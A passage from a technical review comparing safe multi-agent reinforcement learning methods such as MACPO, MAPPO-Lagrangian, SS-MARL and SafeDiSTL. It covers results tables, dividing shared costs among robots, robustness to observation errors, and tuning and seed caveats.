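MACPO exceeded the limit in every case, and with six or nine agents it never got every agent to its goal. SS-MARL succeeded in 93% of runs with six agents but only 3% with nine, so a method could meet the limit without completing the task. The table gives no spread across training seeds, which makes the differences hard to judge. The two methods' costs were also much closer during training than in these final figures.

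During training, SS-MARL's average cost also sometimes rose slightly above the limit before falling again, on two further tasks in which agents arranged themselves around a point or along a line. After training with three agents, SS-MARL could control 96 agents with a success rate above 90% and fewer than five collisions per agent in 200 steps. The original limit was one collision per 100 steps, so these results are good evidence that the skill transfers to more agents, but they don't show that the limit is still met. In tests with small wheeled vehicles, a group of three and a group of six each completed one navigation task without a collision.

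Ying and colleagues tested MAPPO-Lagrangian in two larger teams. In Pistonball, ten pistons moved a ball while keeping their cumulative height under an upper bound. In the wireless task, 25 users shared 16 access points and had to limit how often they transmitted. The results are sizes of violations, not shares of unsafe episodes:

| Method | Pistonball, 10 agents | Wireless task, 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
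| Ying and colleagues' method, local information | 0.049 | 0.193 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, global information | 0.069 | 0.400 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and individual rewards | 0.093 | 1.576 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and neighbourhood rewards | 0.218 | 1.189 |

No method reduced its violation to zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian did much worse in the wireless task when agents had only local information, whether or not their rewards included their neighbours' successes. Ying and colleagues chose settings by grid search and ran three to six seeds. The seriousness of these excesses depends on the thresholds, since an excess of 0.4 would be trivial for a limit of 100 but large for a limit of 1.

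### Dividing the blame for a shared cost

When agents share a cost, it may be unclear whose behaviour should change. In an example from *SafeDiSTL*, three robots push a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways to steer the load around it, while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, the two that should keep pushing forwards may also learn to stop, and the load gets stuck.

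The proposed remedy gives each robot a cost in proportion to its influence. A cost arises only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the episode, and the cost is the increase. If the load is 2, then 5, then 4 centimetres too close to the obstacle, the costs are 2, 3 and 0. The algorithm uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how strongly a small change in each robot's action would have affected the safety margin over the whole episode. If the robots' shares of influence are 80%, 10% and 10%, a cost of 3 becomes individual costs of 7.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 3.

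With unlimited data, penalizing every robot equally for a collision would not bias their training. If one robot's push has no effect on collisions, collisions are equally likely after each of its possible pushes, so the penalties cancel. In a finite batch they cancel only approximately, so teammates' mistakes add noise to that robot's training signal. Dividing the penalty among the robots can reduce this noise, but the resulting gradient may no longer match the gradient of the shared cost. The calculation that divides the penalty also ignores whether a robot's influence increases or reduces the danger, so a robot steering the load away from danger may receive most of the penalty.

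The experiments compared the methods on three kinds of task with six seeds each. The transport episodes required the load to stay at least 0.02 metres from every obstacle. In navigation, four agents had to stay close enough to form a connected network, with no necessary link longer than 3.325 metres. A single violation made an episode unsafe. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team reached its goal safely, followed in brackets by the percentage without a violation:

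| Task | Agents | MAPPO, no limit | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 3 | 8.8 (10.4) | 0.0 (9.1) | 7.0 (33.4) | 35.6 (82.0) |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 3 | 2.5 (4.5) | 0.0 (8.0) | 4.5 (22.8) | 16.2 (55.4) |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 3 | 1.0 (2.6) | 0.0 (7.5) | 2.2 (21.2) | 3.5 (17.4) |
| Navigation | 4 | 0.8 (0.9) | 4.4 (31.3) | 32.8 (56.6) | 43.9 (54.7) |

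MACPO never delivered the load, and with one obstacle it was no safer than MAPPO. SafeDiSTL had the highest rate of safe success throughout, but MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations slightly more often in navigation and in transport with three obstacles. These figures do not show whether MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian met a limit on its average cost.

In the traffic task, six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a shared central area with a safe capacity of about 8,786 vehicles. MACPO spent no measurable time above this limit. SafeDiSTL spent 0.3% as much time above it as MAPPO did, and MAPPO-Lagrangian spent 0.9% as much. However, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

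A version of SafeDiSTL that blames every agent equally helps isolate the effect of dividing the blame. In transport with one obstacle, this version avoided violations in 74% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%, much like the stuck load in the example. In navigation, its safe-success rate was 2.6%, compared with 43.9% when the algorithm divided the blame. Equal blame cannot fully explain the low rate, because MAPPO-Lagrangian also gave every agent the same cost and achieved 32.8%. In traffic, the equal-blame version completed 79% as many trips as MAPPO, which was more than the full method completed, and spent 0.5% as much time above the limit as MAPPO.

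### Errors in what agents observe

All these tests gave the agents correct observations, even if some agents saw only part of the scene. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examined what happens when some observations are wrong. In one of its tests, six agents controlled the two hands in the ShadowHandReOrientation task from Zhao and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

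With correct observations, MACPO had an average episode cost of 66.1 and a reward of 526, while MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.0 and a reward of 619. These figures do not show whether MACPO broke its limit, because Zhu and colleagues compare the total costs with each other instead of with a cost threshold. The task's limit of 0.1 on finger movement defines when a step is unsafe, not how much total cost a policy may incur. A total of 66.1 would meet the limit of 110 that Zhao and colleagues used on this task but would exceed SafePO's usual limit of 25. Zhu and colleagues also define the team's cost as a sum over agents, so the cost per agent could be much lower.

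Bounded errors in three of the six agents' observations raised MACPO's average cost to as much as 130 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's to as much as 21. Even random errors raised MACPO's cost to 129, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's stayed at zero. In the worst cases, reward did not fall, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have missed the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest also comparing the system's predicted cost with its actual cost.

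They derived an upper limit on how much a disturbance at one step can raise the expected cost:

increase ≤ 2m²εLc · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

Here m is the number of affected agents and ε is the size of the largest error. L measures how sharply the agents' policies respond to a change in observation, c bounds one agent's influence on cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The bound is proportional to ε and to the square of m. If the errors continue throughout an episode, the bound gains a term that grows with the cube of the number of agents.

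The measured costs grew more slowly than the bound. The largest increases for MACPO were about 40, 60 and 64 when the errors affected one, two and three agents. Growth in proportion to m² would have taken the increase from 40 to 160 and then 360, so the bound is a cautious worst case.

Even the repaired safety theorem would not cover agents that receive wrong observations, because it applies to the policy they actually follow, and these errors change that policy without any training update. A team trained to use its full cost allowance has no margin for such errors.

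### Tuning, thresholds and seeds

Most of these results come from papers that introduce a competing method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings, and the Def-MARL comparisons confirmed this.

Patel and Truong used SafePO's standard settings for the baselines where such settings existed. This avoids deliberate mistuning, but the comparison was still unequal. Co2PO's learning rate was more than five times MAPPO-Lagrangian's for the policy and 50 times for the multiplier. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier again started at 0.78 and had a learning rate of only 0.00001. A nearly fixed penalty would explain why its costs stayed around 1 or 2 when the limit was 25. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore met the limit, but these tests do not show that it could adjust its behavior to a given limit.

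The comparison in *SafeDiSTL* has a similar weakness. Its agents shared one policy network, which could learn from every agent's experience, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each agent. The equal-blame version also used a shared network, so comparing against it is a fairer test of dividing the blame than comparing against either baseline.

MACPO did poorly in several independent experiments, though poor tuning may explain much of this. In transport and MultiGoal, it gained neither safety nor reward. Zhu and colleagues, who had no training method of their own to promote, also found that it did worse than MAPPO-Lagrangian on both measures. The recovery step is a likely cause, because it can lose reward without improving safety when the estimated cost gradient is mostly noise. The term missing from Lemma 4.3 could make this worse when one agent affects another's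 cost. None of these experiments tested MACPO with the repaired cost estimates, so they cannot separate the effect of the missing term from that of the noise.

Very low limits are a less convincing explanation. The SS-MARL tests allowed only one collision per agent, and a looser limit might have helped MACPO. In one of those tests, SS-MARL found shorter routes when the limit rose from 1 to 6. But MACPO also failed on MultiGoal with a limit of 25, and it had reached zero cost with a limit of 0.2 in the Ant tests of Gu and colleagues. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the limit.

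Some results are too close to interpret with so few seeds. MACPO's cost on the six-agent HalfCheetah was 25.3, which is 0.3 above the limit of 25. The standard deviation over three seeds was 2.4, so the standard error was about 1.4, and an excess of 0.3 is too small to tell a violation from compliance. SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian in transport with three obstacles, 3.5% against 2.2%, is also within the variation between seeds. That variation cannot explain SafeDiSTL's far larger lead with one obstacle, or MACPO's failure to deliver the load in any of 3,000 test episodes.
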